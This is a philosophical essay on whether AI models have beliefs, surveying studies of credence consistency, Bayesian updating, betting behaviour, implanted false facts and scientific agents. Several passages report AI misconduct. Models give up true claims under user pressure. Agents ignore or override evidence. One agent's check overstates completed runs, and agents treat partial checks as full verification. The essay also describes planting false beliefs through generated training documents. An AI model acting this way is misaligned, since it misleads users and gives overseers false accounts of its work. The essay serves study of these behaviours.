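A model that says it doesn't know someone's birthday should also refuse to bet heavily on a date. If it bets anyway, it is hard to say what it believes about the birthday. Interpretationists think a system has a belief if ascribing it predicts the system's behaviour, so they require a model's answers and choices to fit together. For philosophers such as Helton, who think a believer must be able to revise its views, the answers must change when the evidence does.

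Experimenters have tested whether models answer consistently, whether they act on what they say, and whether they yield to evidence but not to mere pressure. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A road atlas gives the same answer every time but doesn't act on it. A flatterer may change his mind when he sees photographic evidence, but he may do so just as quickly when someone disapproves.

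### One credence behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder asked whether a single credence could predict everything a model says and does about a question. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to find out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a certain player was one. In the third, social science, it judged which of two groups in an experiment would score higher.

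For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of these set a probability above which the model should say yes, some gave the costs of different mistakes, and some offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder matched the numbers so that different prompts called for the same choice. For example, a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth

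2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

points on average, so a model should accept it when p is above one third. It should then also screen the patient when the prompt sets a threshold of 33.3%, or when missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one.

Their statistical model assigns each case a number, z, which stands for the language model's credence. The probability the language model states varies randomly around z. For each kind of decision, the chance that it answers yes rises with z, depending on two fitted constants. One is the threshold, the credence at which it answers yes half the time, and the other is how sharply its choices change around that point. With a threshold of one third and a fairly sharp change, a language model might answer yes 94% of the time when its credence is 0.5 and 6% of the time when it is 0.2.

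The researchers then estimated z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and also did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The most capable scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the method also worked when the researchers fitted the constants on two areas and predicted decisions in the third.

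The single probability that the best models stated was over 90% as good a predictor as all their other answers together. Weaker models often had different thresholds for equivalent prompts, and were more reluctant to say yes when the choice was a bet. Their answers still rose and fell with a common credence, but the probability they stated was a poor guide to their thresholds.

This is much stronger evidence than Frankish's conversation about Balzac's wedding, because it covers thousands of answers and predicts answers the researchers held back. It should persuade an interpretationist that these models have credences about such cases. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks a belief must be a lasting inner state. All 16 prompts contained the same patient profile, so a model could answer consistently by working out the risk afresh each time.

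### How much depends on the reasoning already written

Chalmers asked which entity has a model's quasi-beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder ran a test that bears on this. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area, without stating a probability. They then continued from the end of each piece five times, asking for the probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces, as would happen if the answers were 0.3 or 0.5 after one piece and 0.5 or 0.7 after another. If the credence belonged to the trained network alone, it shouldn't matter which piece of reasoning came before the question.

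The differences were large enough to affect decisions, which a share of the variation can't show by itself. Answers given after one piece of reasoning predicted other answers given after the same piece better than they predicted answers given after a different piece, sometimes substantially. They still predicted something about answers given after a different piece, so the network contributes a good deal too. People are similar. Ruth might reach a different view about the best way to work depending on which considerations came to mind first. It seems natural to say that the network tends to form certain views, and that a particular conversation determines which one.

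During a conversation, a model may have no settled answer to something that nobody has written down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model had to choose a secret target and answer yes or no to a user's guesses. The paper reports that the models' targets shifted from turn to turn. A system that can't keep a secret choice fixed may also struggle to keep an unstated belief, although a secret choice isn't a belief about the world.

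### Probabilities that break Bayes' rule

A model could give consistent answers and still respond badly to evidence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' updates departed from Bayes' rule. They applied the rule to each model's own credence before the evidence and its estimates of how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. With some ways of presenting the evidence, models updated in a nearly Bayesian way, while with others they seemed to use a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

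An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.5 that a bridge is closed. It says that a "closed" sign would be up with probability 0.9 if the bridge were closed and 0.3 if it were open. After learning that the sign is up, it should have a credence of

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

but it says 0.9. This breaks Bayes' rule. But if signs are really left up at only one open bridge in ten, the right answer is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), which is 0.9. The model responded to the sign correctly and was wrong only about how often signs are misleading. So its stated numbers can't all be its credences, but this doesn't show that it has no credence about the bridge.

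Reasoning makes a large difference to whether a model's probabilities are consistent and change correctly with evidence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that a person would accept one by one but that guarantee a loss. If a model gives "open" a probability of 0.6 and "closed" 0.5, someone could sell it a ticket on each that pays $1 if correct. The model would spend $1.10 and get back only $1. The researchers also invented kinds of protein, so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and compared the models' updates with the exact posteriors, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the evidence. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run programs,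 they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

These models may only have been doing sums, and correct sums don't establish belief. A bookmaker can calculate the odds on a horse correctly and still believe, against all the evidence, that his own horse will win. This concern applies less to models trained only to predict text, which don't stop to calculate. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models without post-training from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more coherently. Text prediction alone can therefore produce something like sensitivity to evidence, though not necessarily to evidence about anything outside the text.

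Models can also respond too strongly to evidence. If Ruth expects that tomorrow's news will make her more confident that the bridge is closed, she should already be more confident today, so a rational believer can't predict which way her credence will move. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that models break this rule when they answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, because their answers drift at first. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose experiments that fitted their stated beliefs well, but changed those beliefs more with each new result than a rational agent would. This overreaction counts against the idea that models simply stick to what they learned in training.

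### Acting on stated confidence

Several studies have found larger gaps between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. They first checked that the models could bet at all by offering odds that implied a one-in-four chance of a fair coin landing heads. At those odds, a one-dollar bet on heads pays four dollars if it wins, or two dollars on average. Every model except Gemma always bet on the right side.

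The models did much worse on real questions from a forecasting site, where they had to rely on their own credences. At best, they bet on the side favoured by their stated confidence only 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against it. The prompts also showed the market's odds, but this doesn't justify betting against their stated confidence. The odds are evidence about the event, so a model that learned from them should have moved its credence towards them, and even complete trust in them would give it no reason to bet the other way.

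When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from making the most money on average to a more cautious one, however, each model mostly bet on the same side as before. Something stable was guiding the bets that the models' stated confidence didn't reflect. An interpretationist could ascribe whatever credence best fits a model's bets, but would then have to explain why the model's stated confidence differs.

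Pal and colleagues also offered models a search tool and told them to use it only if unsure of an answer. Most used it somewhat more when their confidence was low, but some used it almost regardless of their confidence. When a user told them an answer was wrong, models tended to defend confident answers more than doubtful ones, with many exceptions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best at this, while the Gemini models did no better than the small models. The open models' behaviour became more consistent when they had to write their confidence at the end of the first answer. Perhaps the written number gave them something to act on, as the written reasoning did in Smolin and Wilder's test.

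Penalties for wrong answers, like those Kalai and colleagues proposed, should also make a model more willing to say that it doesn't know. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often informative, but that the models mostly kept answering even when the penalties were high. Perhaps they lack a desire for points rather than a belief.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this problem with a test that assumes nothing about a model's preferences. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in only one. If 30% fully captured the model's view, its diagnosis would add no information about who is ill. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four kinds of medical case. In all 16 combinations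 of model and medical setting, the decisions contained information about the patients that the stated probabilities left out. The gap was small for the strongest models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and about 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

Even this small gap may exaggerate the mismatch. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, and a model's answers vary a little from one run to the next. The decision can therefore add information even if it reflects the same belief as the probability, just as a second reading from an imperfect thermometer adds information about the same temperature. Smolin and Wilder's method averages out some of this noise by using many answers. When they repeated the test with their estimate of z, the most capable models' decisions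 added very little information.

The disagreement between these studies and Smolin and Wilder's is therefore smaller than it looks. Pal and colleagues tested older models and checked whether each bet matched one stated number. Smolin and Wilder allowed a model's threshold to differ from the one in the prompt, as long as it was stable. A model that gives a probability of 60% but refuses a favourable bet fails Pal and colleagues' test, but it can pass Smolin and Wilder's if it is always this cautious. We make the same allowance for people who are nervous about gambling.

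### Pressure without evidence

A user's disagreement is sometimes evidence. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.9 that a bridge is closed, and a user says it's open. If users say this 80% of the time when a bridge is open and 40% of the time when it is closed, the assistant's credence should fall to

0.36 / (0.36 + 0.08) ≈ 0.82

If the probability fell to 0.3, the assistant would be giving in to the user. *BASIL* (2025) studies this tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, called *sycophancy*, by comparing the probability a model states after reading new information with the one that would follow from its earlier probabilities.

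In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed models to give up five claims that much else depends on, such as that the Earth is round, that evolution is true and that two and two make four. For up to 20 turns, a user appealed to the model's trust, raised general doubts about whether it could know anything, and exploited any concessions it made, but never gave specific evidence against the claim.

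All eight models from the autumn of 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, eventually gave way, usually within three to eight turns. Eight newer models, tested in February 2026, held out longer. Some, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked on the older models. But all eight newer models gave way on at least one path, usually after philosophical arguments about the limits of their knowledge.

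The test was strict. A model failed if it gave way in any of five runs, and suspending judgment counted as giving way. If a model had a 10% chance of giving way in each run, and the runs were independent, it would fail on a given claim with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and on at least one of the five claims about 93% of the time. The results therefore show that models sometimes gave way on these claims, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues also didn't try the same conversations on people.

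It is also unclear whether a model that abandons an answer has changed its belief or only what it says. The researchers discouraged playing along and excluded answers that were openly hypothetical, but a model can play along without saying so. A philosophy student may agree in a seminar that she can't know the external world exists, and still run for a bus afterwards. To find out whether a model has stopped believing that two and two make four, we could ask it to add up a bill later in the same conversation; a correct total would mean that only its stated answer had changed.

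Giving way to an argument is also different from giving way to a plea for friendship. Someone who abandons a true belief because of a clever bad argument makes a mistake, but she treats the argument as a reason. On Sellars's view, only something in the space of reasons could make that mistake. By this standard, the newer models improved on the older ones, even though both gave way.

### Facts implanted by training

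Researchers can also deliberately give a model a false belief and see how far it spreads. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) generated many documents that treated a false claim as true and trained models further on them. They then checked whether a model used the claim when reasoning about related matters, whether it kept the claim when challenged, and whether, according to probes, it represented the claim in the same way as things it had learned normally.

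Suppose a model is taught that a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1961. A model that believes this should answer that the bridge was 19 years old in 1950, while one that has only learned to repeat the date might answer that people crossed the river by ferry that year. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on documents containing a false claim often passed such tests, and that this training worked better than stating the claim in a prompt or editing the model's weights directly. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile even after this training, and probes could distinguish them from what the model had learned normally.

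We would expect this if a model's beliefs support one another, because a wrong law of gravity conflicts with almost everything in physics and a wrong opening date conflicts with very little. The result also suggests that training on text can do more than teach a model which sentences to repeat. The models believed something false, but the documents were their only evidence, and Ruth would also get the date wrong if every history of the town had it wrong. Helton would add that the engineers changed the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can revise the belief by itself.

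### Separating what someone believes from what is true

Davidson thought a believer must have the concept of belief, which includes understanding that a person can believe something false. Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can distinguish what a person believes from what is true. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that they gave 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, 13,000 questions about facts and personal beliefs. For example, if a user says "I believe the bridge is open" and asks whether he believes it, the correct answer is yes, even if the bridge is closed.

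PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* reports that newer models correctly recognised a false belief 62.6% of the time when the speaker said "I", but 95% of the time when it belonged to someone called James or Mary. A system with no concept of false belief should do badly in both cases. The difference suggests that the models can represent a mistaken belief, but that when a user states one, they tend to correct it instead of confirming that the user believes it.

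### People are inconsistent too

Defenders of machine belief often reply that people fail in these ways too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after actors had all given an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, and some said later that they had known the answer was wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models depart from the rules of probability in some of the same systematic ways as people.

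People also criticise others for judgments they make themselves. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which people estimated probabilities about a man or a woman and rated someone else who had made such an estimate. Claude always gave that person the lowest score for fairness, even though its own estimates were usually 95% or more.

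The reply shows that a single contradiction doesn't rule out belief, but it doesn't show that any amount of inconsistency is compatible with belief. When Ruth contradicts herself, we can usually explain why (she was tired, say, or wanted to please her boss), and most of what she does still fits one view of the bridge. If it didn't, she would have no belief about the bridge.

So a failure counts against belief only if no credence we could assign to the system would help predict its behavior. Suppose a navigation assistant's answer about whether a bridge was closed depended on whether the user wrote "closed" or "shut", and its choice of route had nothing to do with either answer. It would have no belief about the bridge, though it might have beliefs about other things.

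A perfectly consistent assistant could also fail by responding to the wrong things. One test is to compare how it reacts to a photograph of the traffic and to a bare "Are you sure?" If the photograph changed its answer in 80% of runs and the question in 5%, the assistant would be responding to evidence about the bridge. If the figures were 80% and 78%, it would mostly be responding to being challenged, however well its answers and routes agreed with each other.

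## What observing, acting and checking add in a larger system

To respond to evidence, a system has to recognise what counts as evidence, and its own words usually don't count. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, showed that even a perfect predictor mistakes its own words for evidence once it starts to act. They imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. When the customer corrects it, it agrees that the menu is tacos, but when asked again it says cheeseburgers.

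### Words the system wrote itself

In the simplest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor that observes many of these games learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. The predictor then has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, reads back "box 1", and applies what it learned from the expert to its own choice. It now assigns probability 1 to getting the prize, although the right probability is still one half.

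The bridge predictor can make the same mistake. It starts with a credence of 0.5 that the bridge is closed, and a traffic report of "queue" raises this to 0.8. If the network writes "queue" itself and reads it back as a report, its credence also rises to 0.8, although nobody has looked at the traffic. It picked the word at random, and "clear", which was just as likely, would have lowered its credence to 0.2.

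To avoid the mistake, the system must treat the word as its own act, which tells it nothing about the bridge:

P(closed | it wrote "queue") = P(closed) = 0.5

A camera does provide evidence. If the camera is right 95% of the time and shows the bridge closed, the credence should become

(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

When the system points the camera at the bridge, it can learn from the picture, because the picture depends on the bridge. As Ortega and colleagues put it, a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

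In another simulation, a player chose among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The player imitated an expert who usually chose the best machine. When it treated its own choices as if the expert had made them, it settled on the best machine in only one of three runs. In another run, it chose the same bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds. When it treated its choices as acts, it settled on the best machine in all three runs.

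Relying on one's own earlier words is sometimes appropriate. If a novelist writes that a bridge is closed, the next chapter should take this into account, because the author's words determine the facts of the story. A traffic report, however, is supposed to depend on the traffic. A bare predictor that samples its own text continues a news report the same way it continues a novel.

A system can tell these cases apart only if it has a record of which words it wrote and which came from outside. A conversation loop provides this record by marking the user's words. People seem to have something similar for movement. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the senses, which may be why we can't tickle ourselves.

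Besides having the record, the network must learn to treat the two kinds of word differently. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the network act during training, then showing it what the expert would have done and scoring it on the probability it gave to the expert's action. Recordings of experts generally can't provide this, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the network's own choice. Post-training in which a network acts and receives the results should help it learn the distinction, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

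Plenty of observation also reduces the harm. If the network has wrongly raised its credence to 0.8, two independent camera readings that show the bridge open will lower it to about 0.01.

### Looking things up and running programs

An agent that can search can get evidence newer than its training. If it fetches the council's list of closures after the bridge reopens on Friday, it can find out that its earlier answer is now false. This meets a weak form of the requirement that a believer be able to check what it takes to be true. But the agent still relies on testimony, and it will still be wrong if the council has forgotten to update the list.

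In 2022, Shanahan considered a system that regularly consults a trustworthy website and edits its network to keep its predictions accurate. He allowed that the case for ascribing beliefs to such a system as a whole is stronger, but still urged caution. He argued that when Alice looks up Burundi, more happens than an update to a model of word sequences in her head, and that our talk of belief rests on a shared world and a common evolutionary heritage, which the system lacks. That may explain why we apply the word so easily to people, but it doesn't identify anything the system fails to do when it checks the website.

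When an agent runs a program, the computer determines the output, which may differ from what the agent expected. Looking up other people's words doesn't provide this kind of evidence. If the agent merely writes "the program prints 391" without running it, that sentence is no better as evidence than the "queue" it made up.

An agent can also have direct contact with files. Suppose it takes a report to be in a certain folder, lists the folder's contents and finds nothing. It is in much the same position as Davidson's man who reaches into his pocket for a coin. It can search elsewhere and move the report once it finds it. So the agent has something like Putnam's entry and exit rules for files, even without a body. It could meet the conditions for beliefs about its folders well before it met them for beliefs about bridges.

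### Pictures and robots

A system that accepts images can respond to a photograph of the bridge, not just a description of it. Shanahan doubted in 2022 that this was enough. If a vision model says a picture shows a dog, it may be responding to a kennel that often appears in pictures of dogs. He said that the model's words were merely correlated with the picture, whereas our words are causally related to the world.

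But a photograph does depend causally on what was in front of the camera. The kennel raises a different question about what the model's state has come to track, much as we can ask whether a frog's state tracks flies or anything small and dark. Researchers can test this with pictures of dogs without kennels and kennels without dogs. Shanahan also thought "belief" would be less problematic for a system that made guesses about images, checked them and retrained itself to avoid the false ones. Most vision systems at the time used networks that stayed fixed after training. A system that depends on the user's photographs also can't choose to look at the other end of the bridge.

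Shanahan's 2022 example of a robot that can do this was SayCan, which carried out household tasks. If someone asked it to clean up a spill, a language model scored possible steps by how useful they would be, and a second module used the robot's sensors to score how feasible they were. Suppose the language model scored finding a sponge at 0.6 and finding a paper towel at 0.3, but the second module scored them at 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 for the sponge and 0.27 for the towel, so the robot would look for the towel. The language model need not have registered that there was no sponge, because the second module's scores outweighed its own. Any belief about the sponge would have to belong to the robot as a whole.

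Shanahan objected that SayCan's language model had learned from text rather than by doing things with people, and that the robot used language for very little. He thought an engineer would hesitate to say that a robot with only a handful of actions, in a carefully controlled setting, really understood its situation.

Robots have become much more capable since then, but skill isn't the same as belief. A clumsy person who drops a car part still has beliefs about where it was, and a simple sorting machine can be very reliable without having any. If we wanted to know whether a robot that packs car parts has beliefs about them, we would learn more by emptying one of its bins than by counting its successes. If it looked in the bin, searched elsewhere and later told a worker that the parts had run out, it would be using one finding in several ways. It would also come close to Shanahan's later example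 of the person who looks in the pot and reports back.

### A proof checker as an outside standard

A system without senses can still be wrong about mathematics. People and programs can write proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

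Lean rejects a faulty step even if every reader finds it convincing. Davidson holds that someone who understands error can tell being right from agreeing with other people, and Lean gives a model an external test that separates the two. Writing a proof is an act and doesn't show that the theorem is true, but Lean's response gives the model an observation. If Lean rejects a step and the model identifies the fault and repairs it, the model has corrected itself by a standard it didn't set.

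Causal theories of reference raise no special objection to the model having beliefs about prime numbers. Prime numbers don't cause anything, so if such beliefs required causal contact, people couldn't have them either. The objection that a bare predictor is passive doesn't apply to the larger system, because it tries things and responds to the results.

But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero to give zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 1/0 = 0. This is harmless if everyone knows the convention, but it shows that someone still has to check that a formal statement means what people take it to mean.

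Having a proof that Lean accepts doesn't make a system believe the theorem either. A program that produced random text until Lean accepted some of it would eventually have a proof without believing the theorem. To judge whether a system believed it, we would look at how the system used Lean's error messages, and at whether it later relied on the theorem and looked for the error in a supposed counterexample.

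### Whether agents use what they find

A program whose proofs must pass Lean's checks can't ignore a failed check, but an agent doing experiments can easily ignore a result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields, such as identifying ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the agents' records with categories such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief. In 68% of records, an agent obtained a result and then proceeded without using it. Only 26% of records showed an agent revising a belief because a result had refuted it.

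The kind of loop around the network made little difference. It accounted for 1.5% of the variation in success that the researchers could explain, while the network's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. A larger system lets a network check things, but whether the network makes good use of this seems to depend mostly on the network itself.

The 68% figure needs qualifying. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Agents left results unused most often, in 82% of records, on tasks that mainly involved following a procedure, where they may have had little to revise. An agent might also change its view without recording the change. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work never explicitly stated a belief and then updated it, but it did so when a protocol required it to give each hypothesis a probability and tie every change to evidence. The protocol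 may have caused the updates or only made them visible.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, avoided this problem by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changed. They edited the data accompanying 18 biology questions so that it supported either no answer or a different one. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, but also 83% with no data. When the edited data supported a different answer, only 61% of runs gave that answer. In one case, the researchers deleted a gene from the data, and the agent noted that the gene was missing but still chose it.

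Sticking to a familiar answer can be reasonable. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in a well-known fact, and the new data are 20 times more likely if the fact is false. Its credence should fall only to

0.99 / (0.99 + 20 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83

A careful scientist who kept the old answer would still mention the conflict, but most of the runs that kept it didn't. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93% on the ten gene tasks. So the agents could analyse the data, but what they already knew seems to have competed with it.

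Those agents worked with data that someone else had supplied. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own experiments in simulated worlds, some with real scientific laws and others with altered ones. On altered versions of recently published laws, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 16.7% of attempts when it chose its experiments, compared with 9.7% when it received four preset results. GPT-5.6 Terra did worse when it chose, succeeding in 1.4% of attempts, compared with 8.3% with preset results.

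But when the task supplied both the original formula and the altered one, GPT-6 Astra made accurate predictions in more than 95% of attempts after a single experiment, whichever formula was true. So it could abandon a familiar law when it was given the alternative. Its main difficulty was working out the exact form of a law it had not been given.

*Unsatz* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about agents investigating simulated worlds. In 268 of 490 failed attempts, the agent had already collected enough data for the true law to pass the hidden tests once the researchers fitted its unknown constants. People also fail to see what their evidence supports, which is different from refusing to accept it.

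Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, so the overall rates mean little, but individual trials show agents handling evidence both well and badly. In one trial, an agent's own analysis suggested that drag rose with speed to the power of about 1.54, close to the true figure of 1.6, but the agent reported the familiar law with a power of 1 because it was simpler. In another, an agent noticed that the closest point of an orbit moved from one lap to the next, used this to rule out the usual inverse-square law of gravity, and recovered the correct exponent of 2.3.

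Agents can also mistake their own records for proof that their work has been checked. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes an inspection of 64 of 105 submissions from agents working on open scientific problems. Some agents accepted results despite contradictory evidence, or treated a limited check as if it covered the whole task. In one case, a checker reported that 41 out of 41 runs were complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned experiments. A belief based on such a report is not much better justified than one based on the agent's own unchecked answer.

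Helton holds that a believer must be able to revise its views, and these agents can, at least on some subjects. A stricter view, that a believer must usually respond to what it finds out, would count many of these agents as borderline cases.

### Searle's room

If such a system has beliefs, it isn't obvious which part of it has them. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room, following an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's. Because he still wouldn't understand the conversation, he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

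The *systems reply* is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But a system inside Searle's head might have a belief that he doesn't have. Suppose someone tells him in Chinese that the bridge is closed. If we ask him in English, he has no idea. If we ask in Chinese, he says it is closed and describes a detour. The belief that the bridge is closed predicts his Chinese answers well and his English ones badly, so an interpretationist would ascribe it to the Chinese-speaking system and not to Searle. Searle would say that the system only behaves as if it believed this, but his inability to find the belief in himself doesn't show that he is right.

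The *robot reply* puts the room inside a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach him as additional meaningless symbols. That may be true of the man in the room, but it doesn't follow that the robot has no contact with the bridge. A nerve cell in Ruth's brain has never seen the bridge either. Both replies show that we can't infer what the whole lacks from what a part lacks, but they don't show that the whole system believes anything.

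### Playing a role

Perhaps the candidate is a character that the network and the machine around it produce, rather than either of them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing the helpful assistant specified in its opening instructions. The paper compares the chatbot to an improviser because it starts with a range of possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation proceeds.

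Their analogy is a guessing game like the one in which models failed to keep a secret target fixed. The chatbot may name a different object each time the user regenerates the final answer, though every object fits the chatbot's earlier answers. They note that a private record of the object would easily solve this. A notepad in the larger system can therefore keep the object fixed, which the network alone doesn't do.

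Shanahan and colleagues hold that the network has no beliefs, though the characters it plays can appear to have them. Suppose developers stopped training a network before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it now says that France are the champions. On their view, the network is playing a knowledgeable person as if it were still 2018, so its answer is neither a lie nor an honest mistake.

This account runs into trouble because pretending normally requires beliefs that the pretender isn't acting out. An actor playing a driver who thinks the bridge is closed may know that it is open and drive home across it. Shanahan and colleagues say that with a chatbot it is "role-play all the way down", so nothing corresponds to the actor's own view. But if the character's apparent belief guides everything the system says and does, it is hard to say what makes it a mere performance. They concede something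 like this for systems that can send emails or use other tools, writing that when role play has real effects, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot.

A model may also keep one underlying view of the facts while it plays some roles. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models convincingly played historical figures but their internal markers of truth stayed largely intact, as we would expect if the models were pretending. Training that made models malicious across many subjects changed the markers more. The paper also cites Lampinen and colleagues, who found that a marker of truth can depend on the character the model has adopted. It is therefore too early to say that every character shares one underlying view of the facts.

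*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that we can predict a conversation efficiently by ascribing beliefs to the character in it. On a view like Dennett's, that could be enough for the character to have a mind.

### Model, instance, thread or persona

Suppose that on Friday one user shows an assistant a photograph of cars crossing the bridge. At the same moment, another user shows the same assistant a photograph of the old sign. In one conversation it says that the bridge is open, and in the other that it is closed. The main candidates for the believer are:

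- the *model*, the trained network considered as a mathematical function, which is the same in both conversations;
- a *physical instance*, a piece of hardware running the model, which may handle both conversations at once or only part of either;
- a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it uses;
- a *thread*, a series of instances that pass a conversation from one to the next, even if they run different models;
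- a *persona*, a stable character with its own beliefs, values and traits, which can recur in many conversations.

Chalmers favours threads. A thread continues when a service moves a conversation to another computer or switches to another model, because the new instance receives the conversation so far, which works roughly like a memory. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that someone could in principle switch between two models after every token. The text would probably still make sense, but it is hard to see what would connect the steps apart from the text.

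Beckmann and Butlin argue that there are further connections within a single model. As a network processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each token and draws on them when processing later tokens. Before Claude began writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", it had represented the word "rabbit". If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that a change of model produces a new mind, and prefer virtual instances to threads.

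They also tested whether these stored results carry a persona. In a long conversation, the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into presenting itself as conscious. The researchers altered the results stored from its own earlier turns but left the conversation's text unchanged. They then asked the model who it was, ten times with the original results and ten times with the altered ones. It called itself a ghost in the machine every time with the original results, and a language model every time with the altered ones. This was a small experiment on one model, but it shows that a transcript doesn't contain everything that determines how a character continues.

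These findings lead Beckmann and Butlin to take two further views seriously. On the first, a conversation contains a new mind whenever the persona changes. A critic could reply that a person survives even a drastic change of personality, as Phineas Gage did after an iron rod passed through his brain. On the second, a mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produces a persona, wherever that persona appears. The assistant would then be a single mind that believed on Friday both that the bridge was open and that it was closed. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times because of different experiences. But Ruth can remember what she used to think and notice that she has changed her mind, whereas no information passes between the two conversations.

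The best candidate may depend on the belief. The assistant will say that Paris is in France in almost any conversation, so we can predict a great deal by ascribing that belief to the model or its usual persona. We can predict well from the belief about the bridge only if we ascribe it to the individual conversation.

### What lasts after the conversation

A conversation normally leaves the network's weights unchanged, so a network might help to prove a theorem and then, in its next conversation, describe it as an open problem. The instance that worked on the proof could have believed the theorem even though the model didn't learn it.

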